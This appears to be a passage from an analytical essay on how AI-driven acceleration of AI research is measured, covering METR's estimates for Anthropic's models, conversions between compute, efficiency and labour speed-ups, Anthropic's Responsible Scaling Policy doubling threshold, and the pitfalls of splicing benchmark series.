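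As in 2024, it is hard to tell a jump from a steeper trend. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above a line through the company's earlier frontier models. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was about one point above the same line, within the margin of error. From public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the newer unreleased models rule this out. Adding them moved the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without the mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the points well. A jump and a steeper slope give different forecasts because only a steeper slope would keep widening the gap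 from the old trend.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, but stressed that this estimate was subjective. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. In April, according to an overview of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic had instead attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers and put it at between 1.86 and 4.3 times, depending on where it placed the break in the trend.

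Outsiders cannot check most of this and have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR was still free to say that redactions had affected its case.

OpenAI's base-model loss, which began to fall much faster after February 2026, offers some outside support. It is measured on a fixed set of code, so the change can't be the result of joining different tests. But it covers only OpenAI's pretraining, so it can't confirm a ratio of 1.9 at Anthropic.

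### What "twice as fast" means in other units

The size of a speed-up depends on the quantity measured. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate of progress, effective compute would grow by two years' worth in one year, or 81-fold (9 × 9). If training compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three years' normal growth. Efficiency would therefore have to improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast.

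Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends this reasoning to the labour needed to speed up AI research. Researchers need both labour and experimental compute to find better methods. If both matter equally and compute stays on its old path, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

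The speed-up at Anthropic in the same year can therefore be 2 times when measured by the index, perhaps 3 times by efficiency, and 10 or 12 times by labour. These figures are compatible, and none is the true speed-up of AI progress. Cotra's chain of estimates also depends on a simple economic model, so its agreement with the poll is weak evidence that either is right.

### A safety threshold stated as a rate

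Anthropic's safety policy has used a doubling of this kind as a sign that AI may have begun to accelerate its own development dramatically. The May 2025 version expressed the threshold in effective compute. Anthropic multiplied yearly growth of 4.2-fold in training compute, 2.8-fold in algorithmic efficiency and 3-fold from improvements after training, and got about 35-fold. The threshold was two years of such growth in one year, or 35², which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. The 3-fold figure was an informal guess. Epoch AI later estimated that efficiency gains, including those after pretraining, are between 2- and 50-fold a year. With that range, the same formula gives a threshold between about 70-fold and 44,000-fold.

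In 2026 Anthropic replaced effective compute with "aggregate capabilities", without naming a scale. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from April, set the threshold at double the rate of progress that the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research. AI progress could therefore cross the threshold without speeding up, if the company believed that progress would otherwise have slowed sharply. Anthropic fixed this in July by requiring that the rate also be double the fastest it has observed over at least three model generations without much help from AI, and that the doubling plausibly be due in large part to automated research. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

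Changing a scale's zero or unit does not affect the ratio between two rates, but changing its shape, such as from linear to logarithmic, does. If effective compute grows ninefold every year, it rises at a constant rate on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, each year's gain is nine times the previous year's, so this steady growth would cross the threshold every year.

This problem also affects the policy's definition of doubling, which is as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. The definition compares years rather than points, but someone still has to estimate where the baseline would be after two years, and a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much such choices can matter.

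In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR, working from the private version of the same document, calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads it as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

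No available scale is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The choice of baseline adds to the doubt, because METR's comparison period included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, while the July wording requires the fastest sustained rate. A threshold this open to dispute is a poor trigger for automatic action, though it may still be reasonable for requiring an outside review.

### Whether the fast trend will last

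Some observers think the fast growth since 2024 is temporary, because once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of training compute, developers can increase it only about as fast as they can buy chips. One forecast from early 2026 was that time horizons would be back to doubling every seven months by the end of the year.

Even a temporary burst of faster progress would leave models permanently ahead of the old trend, by two years if the burst lasted two years. Doubling every three and a half months for that long would multiply the time horizon by about 116, compared with 11 at the older pace.

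By November 2026 the main output measures showed no slowdown. METR's new suite gave a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, and the highest score on the Epoch index had risen by more than 17 points a year since GPT-5, compared with an average of 14 a year since the first reasoning models. But Naam's figures for OpenAI's internal work showed slower growth than benchmarks implied.

The forecast may have been right about reinforcement learning but wrong about what would follow it. Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) attributes some of the earlier speed-up to progress becoming easier, as it did when reinforcement learning for reasoning arrived, and sees the later speed-up mainly as evidence that AI now does a great deal of research labour. If so, a single fast trend had different causes in 2025 and 2026, and the later cause may continue after the earlier one runs out.

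The faster pace could still end. In Cotra's model, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace, because ideas get harder to find and the human workforce grows no faster than before. Davidson argues that a doubling without faster growth in compute refutes the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold research back, but that such a shortage could still slow research later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

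### The splice test

Scientists can validly join two data series into one record if both measure the same quantity, they overlap long enough to compare, and the conversion factor between them stays stable.

| Join | Same quantity? | Overlap? | Stable exchange rate? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters to training compute | No | Yes | Only for dense models trained on similar amounts of data | Usable from GPT-3 to Gopher |
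| Training compute to effective compute | Only at the reference date | Mostly in small models | No, it varies with scale and task | Unsound |
| Training compute to inference-time compute | Same unit, different use | Yes | In Hex, but not in language models generally | Unsound |
| Base-model loss to capability index | No | Yes | No, GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points at almost equal loss | Failed in 2024 |
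| Training compute to time horizon | No | Yes | No, it rose about ninefold | Unsound |
| METR's first suite to version 1.1 | Nearly | Yes | No, it differs between weak and strong models | Sound for the long rise, not for its pace |
| Older to newer benchmarks in the Epoch index | By assumption | Patchy | Only if the logistic curve is right | Sound for ranking, doubtful for bends |
| Epoch index to time horizon | No | Yes | Roughly, up to about 12 hours | Useful for rough prediction |

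METR's change of task suites comes closest to NOAA's revision of its calibration scale, because METR ran many of the same models on both suites. However, the two suites give different trends. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, released 21 months later, the time horizon rose 16-fold on the first suite and 59-fold on version 1.1, giving doubling times of 5.2 and 3.6 months. NOAA's old and new scales differed by at most about 0.2 ppm. Kinniment and colleagues have since changed the tasks again, and write in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

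The conversion from the Epoch index to time horizons works reasonably well in the range where researchers can check it, but people now use it mostly outside that range. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours to estimate a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, although METR considered its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

Researchers could make some results from different test suites comparable. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, much as NOAA kept its raw voltages, and run it on every new suite. Running a fixed set of these models would show how much each change of tasks had altered the scale, but only up to the level of the strongest model in the set.
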